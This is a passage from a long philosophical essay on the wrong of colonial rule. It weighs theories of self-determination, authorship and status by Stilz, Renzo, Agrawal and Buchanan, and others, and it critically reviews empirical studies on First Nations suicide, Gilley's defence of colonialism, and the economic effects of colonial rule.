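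The site has a better objection to the ballot itself, which offered statehood or remaining a territory. A 1953 UN resolution had listed a free choice "between several possibilities including independence" among the signs of self-government, but voters in Hawaii who wanted independence could not vote for it. The result shows that people preferred full membership of the United States to second-class membership, which is less than Stilz needs. She says elsewhere that a persistent majority over several votes would be good evidence. Hawaii comes closer to meeting that standard, since its voters had also backed statehood by about two to one in 1940.

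The vote also doesn't show whether Native Hawaiians affirmed statehood, because by 1959 they were a small minority in Hawaii and the majority could have carried it without them. On Niihau, where everyone was Native Hawaiian, people voted 70 to 18 against, though so small an island is weak evidence of how other Native Hawaiians voted. If the support of later arrivals can cancel a wrong to the earlier inhabitants, a coloniser has a reason to encourage settlement. Stilz could reply that Native Hawaiians may still have a claim to autonomy, which she supports for Indigenous peoples generally. But they would then have to ask for less than the state they lost in 1893.

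### Deciding together

Renzo builds on Stilz's work but puts more weight on who makes a people's decisions. He imagines that he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and that an outsider forces them to do what he prefers. He gets his way, but he is still wronged, because he wanted the two of them to decide. Stilz makes the same point about a dean who overrules a department's vote and appoints the candidate Stilz favoured. A Tavran who agrees with every law the foreigners make could have the same complaint.

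Renzo thinks a people must meet two conditions to govern itself. The agency condition is that it can act as a group, because its members keep up shared institutions and understand that they are doing so together. The authorship condition is that what the group does reflects its own members' decisions. Unlike someone in a coma, a person under hypnosis can act, even intentionally, but they carry out the hypnotist's decisions. Renzo thinks a colonised people is like the person under hypnosis. The Tavrans pay taxes and work with officials, so there is still a Tavran political community, but outsiders decide what it does.

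Indirect rule also fails the authorship condition. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania), set up a system of local government through traditional leaders, which he said would begin to involve Africans in governing the country. Renzo doubts that this was realistic, but argues that even if it had worked, British officials would still have had a large say in the laws. Similarly, someone whose thinking is partly controlled by a hypnotist has some influence over what they do but is no longer its only author.

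Renzo's view applies less clearly to a governor who has a veto and never uses it, because every law would then come from local people. They might choose their laws with the veto in mind, but that looks more like giving in to a threat than like hypnosis. Or the unused power might be objectionable in itself, but then the complaint is about domination, and authorship does not explain it.

Stilz and Renzo could also disagree about a Tavra whose people are content with foreign rule. Suppose the foreigners allow a free press and open dissent, and after thirty years most Tavrans sincerely affirm the administration. Stilz does not require full democracy, so she may have to accept that the administration has become legitimate. Renzo could still object that the laws come from outsiders. His view fits the thought that happy subjects can be wronged, but he has to explain why they should mind where their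 laws come from.

### Ruling a people and absorbing it

Renzo objects that Ypi's account also covers annexations such as Russia's of Crimea in 2014, so he has to say how colonial rule differs from them. Officially, 96.77 percent of Crimean voters chose to join Russia, but they voted after Russian troops had taken control. Crimeans stopped taking part in Ukraine's decisions and, at least formally, began taking part in Russia's. Annexation ends a people's separate political life, or removes the people from the larger political life it belonged to, so no separate will remains for anyone to control. Renzo compares this to putting someone in a coma, so annexation is not necessarily a lesser wrong than colonial rule.

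On this view, France annexes Libya in Stilz's example rather than colonising it, and Libya ceases to exist as a group that could make decisions. Renzo can still condemn the annexation, but his account of what is distinctive about colonialism does not cover it.

Real cases are harder to classify. France declared Algeria part of its own territory in 1848 but denied most Algerians full citizenship for about a century, and Renzo treats them as colonised. In 2019 he wrote that no commentator had called the annexation of Crimea colonial. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many have described Russian rule there as colonial. These examples do not refute Renzo, who offers only the central features of colonialism and expects borderline cases, but they make it harder to cite common usage as evidence against Ypi.

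### Control without authority

Renzo adds the condition that colonisers control a people by exercising authority over it. Tavra might be independent while a foreign state determines many of its laws by bribing or blackmailing its president, or by regularly altering the count in its elections. Renzo accepts that this would subject the Tavrans' will to the foreigners' will, but denies that it would be colonial domination.

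He adds the condition because authority takes away a people's right to complain, which secret control leaves in place. When a foreign state rigs an independent country's election, it violates a right of that country, which can demand an apology and compensation. A colony has no such claim, because the law entitles the coloniser to overrule it. It also usually can't sign treaties, so it can't change what other states owe it. Renzo thinks colonial rule wrongs a people both by taking over its decisions and by denying it any right to complain about this.

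This may seem to give colonisers too much credit, since many people would say that conquest never gave Britain a right to rule anyone. Renzo offers an alternative version, in which a colonised people keeps its right to govern itself but the coloniser treats it as having none. This version is easier to accept because it requires only that the outsiders claim authority and act on the claim.

The authority condition excludes rule through bribed ministers and rigged elections. Renzo also excludes threats, embargoes and loans to desperate governments, but because they leave the people as the author of its choice. If a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open a safe, you still decide to open it, and other people could ask whether you decided well. That question would make no sense if the robber had hypnotised you. Likewise, a country that gives in to an embargo has made its own decision,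 though under duress.

The two are harder to separate in practice. A president who gives in to blackmail also weighs a threat and decides. Presumably the difference is that blackmail bypasses the country's way of making decisions, while its parliament can debate an embargo. But lenders often put their terms to a finance minister in private, and parliament may hear of them only when it is too late to refuse. Renzo's distinction then depends on how much the people's institutions had a chance to consider.

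The authority condition helps to distinguish colonialism from other kinds of interference, including most of what historians call informal empire, but those other kinds can still do harm. The foreign state that bribes Tavra's president still displaces the Tavrans as authors of their laws. In one respect they may be worse off than a colonized people, who know that a foreign governor rules them. The Tavrans may go on voting for years without knowing that they have a legitimate complaint.

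### Dissenters and tyrants

Some people in every country reject its institutions. Stilz asks that a wide majority affirm them, so she has to explain why the rest are not wronged. She argues that everyone has a duty to support some reasonably just state, because without one nobody could settle disputes about rights impartially. An anarchist who refuses every possible state fails in that duty. She adds that individuals scattered across a country cannot form a government of their own. In *Reply to My Critics*, Stilz (2021) says that her theory gives weight only to the actual wills of "cooperators", who have a claim against alien rule.

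Renzo goes further. For his purposes, a French citizen with no commitment to making decisions with the French is not a member of the French political community. If someone colonised France, this citizen might suffer violence and exploitation but not the distinctive wrong of colonialism. That answers Valentini's worry about anarchists, though it means that two neighbours under the same foreign law may not both have this complaint. This is less strange than it sounds, because closing a church also wrongs its congregation in a way that it does not wrong people who never go.

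Stilz's requirement that a group be concentrated in a territory is more troubling, because states can scatter a group. The Chagossians whom Britain removed from their islands now live mostly in Mauritius, Seychelles and England. It would be perverse if their removal had weakened their claim to decide the islands' future. In her reply to Getachew, Stilz says her theory can include claims to land as a remedy for colonial wrongs, and the Chagossians would need a claim of that kind.

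Many colonised peoples had already lived under local tyrants, who shut the majority out of decisions. Renzo argues that colonisers still wronged these peoples, even if they had no control for colonisers to take. In Renzo's analogy, a hypnotist who takes over a person already under another hypnotist's control still violates that person's right to decide. Renzo also says that tyranny and colonialism are different wrongs. Under a local tyrant, some members of the community have far too much influence over its decisions, while under colonial rule another community has taken over those decisions.

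This is the weakest part of Renzo's argument. If a tyrant's decrees count as the people's own decisions because the tyrant belongs to the people, then the authorship condition is very easy for local rulers to meet and very hard for foreign ones. Most of the tyrant's subjects have no more say than they would under a foreign governor. Renzo grants that they may not care which of the two rules them, but he can still say that other states, unlike the tyrant, owe it to the people as a whole to leave its decisions alone.

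### Affirmation that rulers manufacture

Stilz says that affirmation does not count if it comes from fear or indoctrination, so a foreign ruler could not satisfy her by indoctrinating people to support it. This is one reason why minimal justice includes freedom of conscience, speech and association. Walzer wants outsiders to presume that a government suits its people unless it commits massacres or comparable crimes. Stilz disagrees, because she thinks nobody can presume this about people who are not free to say otherwise.

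Renzo discusses French efforts to turn colonised people into Frenchmen. The historian Oludare Idowu describes the ideal *assimilé* in Senegal as someone who lived under French law, thought in French and felt most at home in French society. During the Algerian war, the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon described a detention camp at Berrouaghia where guards made prisoners shout for hours that they did not belong to the independence movement, and then that they were French. Renzo argues that giving people the vote after such treatment only strengthens the coloniser's control, because the coloniser has replaced the voters' judgement with its own.

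That is convincing about Berrouaghia but less so about Senegal. Léopold Senghor went to French schools, sat in the French parliament and became independent Senegal's first president in 1960. He used what France had taught him for his own purposes. Ordinary schooling also shapes people's loyalties everywhere. French teachers once punished Breton children for speaking Breton, and few people now think this makes votes in Brittany worthless.

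Stilz's freedoms offer a better test than the origin of people's beliefs. To pass, people must be able to hear the case against their rulers, argue for it and organise around it. Hawaii in 1959 probably passes, even though an 1896 law had made English the language of its schools. But the test is limited, because someone who has never learned their grandparents' language may be free to speak and still find some of the alternatives hard to imagine.

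### Unjust communities

Stilz's view sometimes allows foreign rule to continue. A colonial power may now protect basic rights even though the people do not affirm its rule. If one part of the population would oppress another after independence, Stilz gives priority to minimal justice, because people living under repression could not freely affirm their new state either. Foreign rule can then be "provisionally legitimate" until the people can sustain decent institutions. This position is closer to Mill's than one might expect, and it conflicts with Resolution 1514.

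Unlike Mill, Stilz denies that the coloniser may judge whether a people is ready to govern itself. Ideally, an impartial international body would decide this and run the transition, handing over powers in stages as local institutions proved capable. The United Nations did something like this in East Timor, which it administered from 1999 until independence in 2002. If past exploitation left a people unable to govern itself decently, the former coloniser may owe it help. In Tavra, Stilz could accept foreign rule for a time after the civil war, but the foreign state would have to give up the power to decide when its rule ended.

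Many unjust governments meet Stilz's minimum, and she thinks outsiders should sometimes leave them alone. Wellman doubts that legitimate states have such a right to do wrong. He does not think the value of collective self-determination lets a state violate people's rights when an individual may not. Even if it did, he argues, it would protect only injustices against the state's own citizens. Stilz replies that the protection comes from respect for a legitimate procedure in which the citizens have an important interest.

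If an independent Tavra voted to underfund the schools in its poorest region, the procedure would give outsiders a reason not to impose a better budget, but it is much harder to see why the procedure should protect a law that took the region's land. Wellman's doubt still does little to support a coloniser's case, since Altman and Wellman (2009) had defended a collective right to self-determination for states that adequately protect human rights.

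### Whether affirmation matters for its own sake

Stilz's argument depends on affirmation having value beyond the peace and stability it brings. Chan (2024), in *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, a master's thesis at Georgia State University, gives two reasons to doubt that affirmation has intrinsic value. One is that if it did, some immoral acts would be intrinsically valuable. Stilz can partly answer this, since affirmation counts in her theory only where the state protects basic rights. But citizens of a decent state may take pride in fighting an unjust war together, and it is hard to believe that their shared enthusiasm makes the war better.

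Chan also argues that appealing to people's interest in governing themselves confuses intrinsic with extrinsic value. Stilz may be able to concede this and keep most of her argument. A grandfather's watch can matter to someone for its own sake even though its value depends on who wore it. In the same way, a people's institutions could matter to it because of who made them, and better ones from abroad would not replace them.

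Chan considers basing the argument on the duty to support just institutions instead, but finds this incomplete where moral duties conflict. It would also bring back the difficulty about Libya, because if France governed Libya justly, Libyans could fulfill that duty by supporting French rule.

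## Status: being treated as unfit to govern oneself

A Tavran might not care who wrote the laws but still mind what the foreigners' presence implies about Tavrans. On one view, foreign rule wrongs people by ranking them below their rulers, usually as unable to manage their own affairs. Colonisers often made this ranking explicit, as Mill did when he placed whole societies below a threshold of civilisation and compared them with children.

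### Learning to feel inferior

Defenders of empire often listed the diseases it had cured and the roads and railways it had built. The poet Aimé Césaire, from the French Caribbean island of Martinique, answered them in his *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950). In the passage reprinted in *Between Colonizer and Colonized*, he points to the thousands of men who died building one of those railways, and to the religions and institutions that colonisers destroyed. He adds that colonisers taught millions of people "to have an inferiority complex, to tremble, kneel, despair". Nobody in Tavra has died building a railway or lost a religion, so his charge that colonisers teach people to feel inferior is the one most likely to apply there.

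*Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (Lukes, 1997) notes that Frantz Fanon, who also grew up in Martinique, began *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) by quoting Césaire's words about fear and inferiority. Fanon described Martinicans who practised speaking like Parisians, because the better their French was, the closer they came to counting as white. He thought their sense of inferiority began with economic inequality, which they came to see as a fact about themselves. For Lukes, the injustice in such cases is that the dominant culture takes over its victims' point of view.

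Having the vote does not end this kind of ranking. Men in Martinique had been French citizens since 1848 and had voted for members of the French parliament for most of that time. A complaint about rank can also lead to a demand for equality within the ruling state rather than for independence. Césaire at first sought that equality, and in 1946, as a member of the French parliament, he sponsored the law that made Martinique a full French department.

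Colonial governments also differed in how much they taught people to despise themselves. In *On Relational Injustice*, Brian Wong argues that colonialism would have wronged people through unequal relations even if it had benefited them on balance. But Wong accepts that some colonial projects may not have made people absorb bigoted views of themselves. If Tavran children grow up confident and learn their own history at school, this part of Césaire's charge does not apply to the administration.

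### Preferring a bully of one's own

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin argues that people sometimes prefer harsh rule by their own kind to gentle rule by outsiders because they want recognition. Oppressed nations and classes, he says, often want others to see them as agents with a will of their own. They want "not to be ruled, educated, guided, with however light a hand", as if they were not quite fully human. A bully from their own group may at least treat them as rivals, and so as equals. Berlin uses this to explain Kant's remark that paternalism is the worst despotism imaginable. Paternalism may oppress people less than open tyranny does, but it insults their sense that they are entitled to run their own lives.

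Berlin also says that only members of one's own society can give this recognition. On his account, a foreign administrator's low opinion still matters, because a group's recognition confers little status unless the group is itself free from outside control. Other Tavrans may admire a Tavran judge, for example, but they all know that a foreigner can overrule her.

Berlin sympathised with the wish for recognition but did not treat it as a guide to what is right. He thought it was close to, but different from, the wish for freedom, and that people who confuse the two can submit to a dictator and call themselves liberated. The wish is not universal either, since Hechter's cases include people who accepted foreign rulers. The bully in Berlin's example recognises his victim "as a man and a rival", but a Tavran woman whom such men would keep out of public life gets no recognition from them and might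 reasonably prefer the foreigners.

### Feeling humiliated and having reason to

In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. An institution humiliates people, in his sense, if it gives them a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. People can feel humiliated without such a reason. They can also have one and not feel humiliated, as in Lukes's example of Jews in the Diaspora, who sometimes found subtle ways to avoid the feeling.

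Petitions, revolts and surveys are therefore evidence of what people felt, but they do not settle whether a government humiliated its subjects. Whether foreign rule measurably harmed people, for instance by damaging their health, is a separate question, since a healthy and cheerful people might still have good reason to object to how its rulers treat it.

Margalit thinks people have a sound reason to feel humiliated when institutions treat them as less than human, take away basic control over their lives or reject them from the human community. Lukes objects that this doesn't resolve the difficulty, because people also disagree about which practices do these things. Margalit would presume that vulnerable minorities are right about what humiliates them. Lukes doesn't trust them to be right even most of the time, since people may take offence out of dogmatic belief or because it helps to mobilise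 supporters.

Lukes prefers a narrower idea, ascriptive humiliation, in which the powerful mistreat people for what they are rather than for anything they have done. His example is the Europeans' Club in George Orwell's novel *Burmese Days*, which keeps out non-whites. The people it excludes lose the advantages of membership, and the reason for their exclusion also injures them. By this standard, a rule that no Tavran may head the administration, however good her record, would humiliate Tavrans. The foreign state could repeal that rule and appoint a Tavran governor, but she would still answer to a foreign government that Tavrans cannot remove.

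### The nonautonomy assumption

In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) define a fundamental wrong as one from which the other serious wrongs derive, or one that violates a more basic moral principle than the others do. Their account centres on rank. They argue that colonisers regarded the colonised as incapable of managing their own affairs, like minors or mentally incompetent adults, which they call the nonautonomy assumption. In their view, this assumption encouraged colonisers to take away self-government and made severe economic injustice and humiliation easier. For example, an official who thinks colonised people cannot judge their own interests can dismiss their complaints about wages as easily as their requests for a vote.

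Agrawal and Buchanan think denying that people are autonomous is more basic than denying them political self-management. Their account therefore covers neocolonialism, because foreigners can go on treating people as incompetent after colonial rule ends. It also covers internal colonialism, in which a state treats a group within its own borders much like a colony. In Canada, for example, the government department in charge of Indigenous affairs reported in 1876 that its legislation treated Indigenous people as "wards or children of the State".

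Agrawal and Buchanan complain that Stilz, Renzo and Ypi concentrate on the political structure of colonialism and neglect or completely ignore economic injustice and humiliation. They also say that these rival accounts make neocolonialism and internal colonialism unintelligible. This second claim is too strong, since Renzo can call neocolonialism a different wrong that resembles colonialism. Agrawal and Buchanan's own account also has a gap on neocolonialism, because a foreign mining company can exploit a country while thinking its ministers extremely capable, and may bribe them for that reason.

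### Weltman's reply

Weltman answers that Agrawal and Buchanan have changed the question. If colonialism is wrong per se, every case is wrong, even the kindest imaginable. But the kindest case may not involve a fundamental wrong, meaning one that explains or seems to justify the other wrongs. Similarly, forging a will is wrong even if the forger gives all the money to orphans. Greed may explain most real forgeries, but a philosopher asking what is wrong with forgery as such can leave greed out.

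Ypi, Stilz and Renzo all ask what is wrong with colonialism even in its most benign form. Ypi lists torture, slavery and racial discrimination among the wrongs of colonialism before she sets them aside. Agrawal and Buchanan argue that, because many other regimes also fail these writers' criteria, the writers cannot mean a wrong unique to colonialism and so must mean its fundamental wrong. But a wrong of colonialism per se need not be unique to it, so Weltman is right that the charge of neglecting colonialism's other wrongs fails.

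He also thinks their account of the fundamental wrong is mistaken. He finds their definition unclear, and takes it to mean the wrong that seemed to justify exploitation and humiliation. On any plausible definition, he argues, typical and terrible cases of colonialism should involve that wrong. He gives three in which he thinks the nonautonomy assumption was missing, at least at first:

- **Virginia.** King James I's charter for the colony called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages", but it also let the colonists coin money to make trade with them easier. It therefore treated them as able to bargain.
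- **Algeria.** France invaded on the pretext that the ruler of Algiers had struck its consul in the face. The blow would have been less of an insult if the French had regarded Algerians as children.
- **Korea.** Japan wanted security and a larger international role. Its colonial government treated Koreans as potential Japanese citizens, and clashed with Japanese settlers who disapproved.

Virginia is the weakest of these examples. The charter also expresses the hope of bringing the inhabitants "to human Civility, and to a settled and quiet Government", which implies that they had no proper government. The English could easily have thought them able to trade furs but unfit to govern themselves. The blow in Algiers shows that the French took its ruler seriously, but it doesn't show what they thought of his subjects. The French later denied most of them full citizenship. Korea is a better example,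 although Koreans living in Korea never got to vote in a Japanese parliamentary election.

Agrawal and Buchanan could also reply that the assumption of human inequality need not have been a motive for conquest. *So What's Wrong with Colonialism?* also treats this assumption as the foundation of colonialism, but distinguishes it from causes such as greed for land and labour. Greed explains why colonisers came, while the assumption helps explain why they killed and dispossessed people so readily.

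That still leaves rulers who think a people is fully capable of governing itself but govern it for profit anyway. Agrawal and Buchanan say that these rulers' assumption could also be called an assumption of inferior status, and such rulers do treat the people's interests as less important than their own. But any robber treats his victims' interests the same way, so this broader version is much less specific to colonialism.

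### Whether a respectful ruler escapes the objection

Even if the administrators in Tavra learn the language, listen politely and never describe Tavrans as children, their rule may humiliate Tavrans. In *Decent equality and freedom* (1997), Margalit says that the humiliation in unequal or coercive treatment depends partly on what the treatment communicates. If the administrators refuse to leave because they think Tavrans would govern badly, they express a low opinion of Tavrans. If they stay because they want Tavra's harbour, they may think highly of Tavrans' abilities, but they put their own convenience above what Tavrans want.

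The foreigners can have a low opinion of Tavra's ability to govern itself without insulting its people. Just after a civil war, for example, Tavra may have too few judges to run its courts. Governments sometimes suspend self-government at home too. Italy dissolves town councils that the mafia has infiltrated and sends in commissioners for up to two years. The people of those towns may resent it, but the same law applies to every Italian town, and they help elect the parliament that could repeal it. The Tavrans, by contrast, live under a rule that the foreign state does not apply to its own citizens, and they have no say in how long it lasts.

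So the objection would not apply to a foreign ruler who governed for a limited time at the request of people who could have refused, as the podestà did in Genoa. The Genoese clans distrusted one another, but nobody thought this made the Genoese unfit to govern themselves.

Stilz's example of France annexing Libya is harder for the status view to explain, because no Libyan ranks below a French citizen. Berlin could say that France had failed to recognise Libya as a nation with a will of its own. But France might think Libyans fully able to govern themselves and annex Libya anyway because it wants a larger country. The Libyans' complaint would then be that France ignored their decision, which is closer to Renzo's objection than to one about rank.

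### An insult that nobody notices

Suppose a file in the foreign ministry describes the Tavrans as children, and no Tavran will ever read it. The philosopher Daniel Statman argues in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* that humiliation requires an actual threat to a person's self-respect or a fall in it. On this account, the file humiliates nobody as long as the Tavrans' self-respect is safe. On Margalit's account, the Tavrans may have a sound reason to feel humiliated even if they don't know it.

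Statman's account fits ordinary speech better, since it is odd to talk of a humiliation that nobody feels. But people can be wronged without noticing. A doctor who thinks her patient too simple to choose a treatment might hide the diagnosis and choose for him. Even if he recovers and never finds out, she has wronged him by making a decision that was his to make. If she thought him simple but told him everything and followed his choice, it is hard to see how she would have wronged him. Similarly, the file matters if officials act on it by keeping Tavrans out of decisions.

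The status objection therefore depends heavily on the authorship objection. The doctor's contempt makes her conduct worse, but if her conduct stays secret, the wrong that remains is mostly that she took the decision away from her patient. Orwell's club may insult people without taking any decision away from them, but everyone would notice that insult.

There is still good reason not to make everything depend on what people notice. Berlin observes that people whom others do not recognise may begin to doubt their own claim to independence. By then they may see nothing insulting in their rank. Statman can count their loss of self-respect, but people born into that rank may never have thought more highly of themselves.

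### Community control and youth suicide

If denying people control over their affairs also does measurable harm, some of it might appear in health records. In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde looked for such harm among First Nations, the largest group of Indigenous peoples in Canada. They used coroners' records from British Columbia for 1987–1992. The yearly suicide rate among Native people aged 15 to 24 was 108.4 per 100,000, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province.

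They thought that young people are in more danger when they cannot see themselves as the same person over time, and that losing a shared culture makes it harder to do so. In earlier interviews, more than four in five of about fifty suicidal adolescents could give no reason why they were still the same person despite the changes in their lives, while other adolescents in psychiatric hospitals always could.

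To test the theory on whole communities, they looked for six markers of a community's efforts to preserve its culture and regain control of its affairs. Youth suicide was less common where each marker was present:

| Marker | Yearly rate per 100,000 with the marker | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early pursuit of land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Most pupils in schools the community runs | 71.1 | 116.2 |
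| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |

The rate was 137.5 in communities with none of the markers, and communities with all six had no youth suicides.

The result for self-government depends on very few deaths. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing communities, and the published rate implies that two of them died by suicide over the study period. At the rate found elsewhere, about thirteen would have. The gap is large, but three more deaths would have more than doubled the rate. The communities with all six markers were by definition self-governing, so their record of no suicides comes from the same small group.

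Chandler and Lalonde also stress that 111 of the 196 bands, the legally recognised First Nations communities, had no youth suicides. This is weaker evidence of real differences between bands than it seems, because if the 97 youth suicides had fallen at random on bands of equal size, about 120 bands would have had none. Chandler and Lalonde recognised the problem of small numbers and also compared 29 larger alliances of bands. Six of these had no youth suicides, which would be hard to explain by chance unless the six were small.

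The follow-up, *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, covers 1993–2000 and includes adults. It adds two markers: a majority of women on the band's council and local control of child and family services. Suicide rates were again lower where each of the original markers was present, and communities with all eight had no youth suicides. Chandler and Lalonde also combined measures such as unemployment and crowding to test whether poverty explained the pattern. The correlation between the combined measure and suicide was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. But nearly all the communities were poor, so the differences between them may have been too small to reveal the effect of poverty.

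None of this shows that local control prevents suicide. Chandler and Lalonde accept that something else may explain both local control and lower suicide rates. A well-organised community may be better at winning powers from the government and at looking after its teenagers. Causation could also run the other way, if communities grieving several deaths have less energy for land claims, or if officials hand powers first to communities that seem to have fewer problems. The evidence would be stronger if suicide rates fell in the same communities after they gained control, but not in similar communities that had yet to gain it.

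Even if local control protects young people, it may not do so by reducing humiliation, which neither study measured. A school that the community runs might help because its teachers know the families. Canada had also banned Indigenous ceremonies and taken children away from their parents, while the administration in Tavra leaves language and religion alone. The studies are therefore weak evidence that low rank alone would harm the Tavrans. But if local control saves lives, even an administration that cares only about results has a reason to hand over the schools and clinics.

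## Did colonial rule make people better off, and would it matter?

Defenders of empire often argue that foreign rule saved lives and made people richer, whatever it did to their status. This is hard to check. Indians earned slightly more on average in 1947, when British rule ended, than in 1757, when the conquest of Bengal began. To know whether the British deserve credit or blame for that, we would have to know how Indians would have fared without them.

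### Better off than under what?

Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Colonial Persistence*, show how much the answer for India depends on how its economy would have grown without British rule. If India would otherwise have grown like China, which Europeans colonised later and more lightly, British rule made only a modest difference to income per person. If India would have grown like Thailand, which kept its independence, British rule made Indians poorer. But Indian incomes had been falling before the conquest, and if they would have kept falling, British rule made Indians richer.

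None of these comparisons isolates the effect of colonial rule. Under British pressure, Thailand signed a treaty in 1855 that capped its import duties at 3 percent, and China fought two wars with Britain and a catastrophic civil war. India's earlier decline might have ended by itself. Even the countries that stayed independent don't show what a world without European empires would have been like, because the empires affected their development too.

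Popular arguments tend to ignore the problem. Fenske and colleagues cite the Indian politician Shashi Tharoor, who blames British rule for the fall in India's share of world output from 27 percent in 1700 to 3 percent in 1947. But a country's share falls whenever other countries grow faster, even if its own people are no poorer.

The answer also depends on whose welfare one counts, and when. A railway may enrich landowners and ruin boatmen. Some forced labourers may have died building a road that later made their great-grandchildren richer.

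### Gilley's case for colonialism

The political scientist Bruce Gilley argues in *The Case for Colonialism* (2018) that Western colonial rule from the early nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century mostly benefited the people under it, and that they mostly accepted it. He credits it with schools, public health, better administration and the end of slavery, and blames anti-colonial governments for much of the misery that followed. He wants weak states to revive colonial methods of government, let Western states run some of their services, or even host new Western colonies, if the colonised consent.

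Third World Quarterly published Gilley's article in September 2017. Thousands of academics signed petitions demanding its retraction, and fifteen of the journal's thirty-four board members resigned. The journal withdrew the article after its editor received threats of violence, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the article was wrong. Academic Questions, the journal of an American association to which Gilley belongs, republished it in 2018. Taylor (2018) argues in *The Case Against the Case for Colonialism* that the article met none of the criteria for retraction and that critics should rebut it instead.

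Gilley is right that many studies of colonialism compare colonies only with other colonies, and so cannot show what colonialism itself did. He suggests comparing colonies with countries that lacked "a significant colonial history". His eight examples include Haiti, where French planters held about 455,000 people in slavery by 1789; Guatemala, which Spain ruled for nearly three centuries; and Libya, which Italy ruled from 1911 until the Second World War. Gilley might defend the first two on the grounds that they became independent around the time his period begins, but that defence does not apply to Libya. If Haiti is wrongly counted as uncolonised, its poverty becomes evidence in favour of colonialism.

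Gilley's choice of period also helps his case. Cato Unbound's *Case against historical anachronism* (2017) points out that he defends only the later part of a long history that included plunder and forced conversion. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, so starting in the early nineteenth century lets him credit European states with ending the trade without blaming them for having run it.

Gilley's main example is Guinea-Bissau, where Amílcar Cabral's movement began a war against Portugal in 1963. He writes that rice production fell from a peak of 182,000 tons under the Portuguese to 80,000 tons in 1980, and that life expectancy has risen less than half as fast since independence as it did in the late colonial period. These are serious failures. But he compares the best colonial year with a year soon after a long war, and he blames the war entirely on the side that wanted independence,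 even though Portugal could have left, as France had left neighbouring Senegal. Cabral's party also took power in Cape Verde, another former Portuguese colony, which has held free elections since 1991 and where life expectancy is now well above seventy.

### Whether people accepted it

Gilley argues that people accepted colonial rule. His evidence is that millions of them moved towards areas under it, sent their children to colonial schools, reported crimes to colonial police and fought in colonial armies. He adds that Europeans could not have ruled so many people with so few troops if most of those people had objected. This does count against the idea that everyone under colonial rule was always resisting it.

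Reporting a burglary to the only police force in town does not show that someone accepts the government that runs it. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was asleep when others carried him onto a ship, and who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Some of the people Gilley quotes also changed their minds, or had reason to be careful about what they said. He quotes Patrice Lumumba's praise of Belgian rule from a book he dates to 1962, after Lumumba's death. Lumumba wrote the book around 1956, in a colonial prison, and hoped to publish it in Brussels. As prime minister, at the Congo's independence ceremony in 1960, he called Belgian rule a humiliating slavery. Gilley also quotes a governor of the Gold Coast who took wartime enlistment in the army as a sign of loyalty. In 1948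 colonial police in Accra shot dead three veterans of that army who were marching to deliver a petition.

Gilley thinks future colonies need neither a referendum nor the support of representative groups at first. In his view, the foreign state shows its legitimacy by its ability to "win compliance from key actors and get the job done". Any competent conqueror with a few local allies could pass this test, so Gilley's promise of consent is nearly worthless.

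### Islands and the wind

*Colonialism and Modern Income* (Feyrer and Sacerdote, 2007), the study most favourable to colonial rule, covers 81 islands in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. Each extra century as a colony was associated with about 42 percent higher income per person in 2000. Islands with a longer colonial past also had lower infant mortality.

Europeans might have colonised the most promising islands first, so Feyrer and Sacerdote also used wind patterns to estimate the effect of colonial rule. Prevailing winds made some islands easier for sailing ships to reach, but should have little effect on incomes now that ships have engines. When they considered only the differences in colonial history that wind patterns predicted, the gain was even larger, at 67 percent per century. This figure is less certain because the winds predicted colonial history only fairly weakly. Ships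 that could easily reach an island could also trade with it, so this method cannot fully separate the effects of colonial rule from those of contact with Europeans.

Nearly all of these islands were colonies at some time, so the study mostly compares long and short colonial rule. Years as a colony after 1700 were associated with larger gains than earlier years, and Spanish and Portuguese rule did less good than rule by other powers. Islands that were still colonies in 2000 were much richer than the others, which may partly reflect money from the ruling country.

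A larger problem is that the people who are better off often aren't descended from the people Europeans first ruled. Feyrer and Sacerdote cite an estimate that Puerto Rico had 60,000 Taínos before Spanish settlement began in 1505 and 1,500 by 1530. No Indigenous people survived in Jamaica by the time Britain took it in 1655. Bermuda, the richest island in the study, had no inhabitants when the English settled it. Feyrer and Sacerdote say that they measure only the living standards of people alive today, and that islanders since first contact may have lost more than they gained.

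### Princes and British officials in India

Researchers can compare direct and indirect colonial rule within India. In 1911 about a quarter of Indians lived in princely states, which ran their own internal affairs while Britain controlled their defence and foreign policy. The districts Britain had ruled directly had better harvests after independence, but this may reflect the quality of the land, since the British had tended to annex areas with more rain and less bare rock.

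Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, avoided this problem. From 1848 to 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, refused to recognise adopted heirs and annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Whether a prince died without a natural heir in those years was largely a matter of luck, so it should affect how many schools his state had in 1991 only by bringing the state under British rule.

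On this comparison, the British districts no longer show an advantage in farming, and they did worse in other respects. In 1981 and 1991, 37 percent fewer of their villages had a middle school and 46 percent fewer had a good road. In the early 1990s, their infant mortality was about a third higher and their poverty rate nearly 40 percent higher. As a check, Iyer looked at rulers who died without an heir after Britain had abandoned Dalhousie's policy, and found no significant overall gap in public services. The main weakness is that Dalhousie successfully annexed only four states in this way, so the results depend heavily on a few places.

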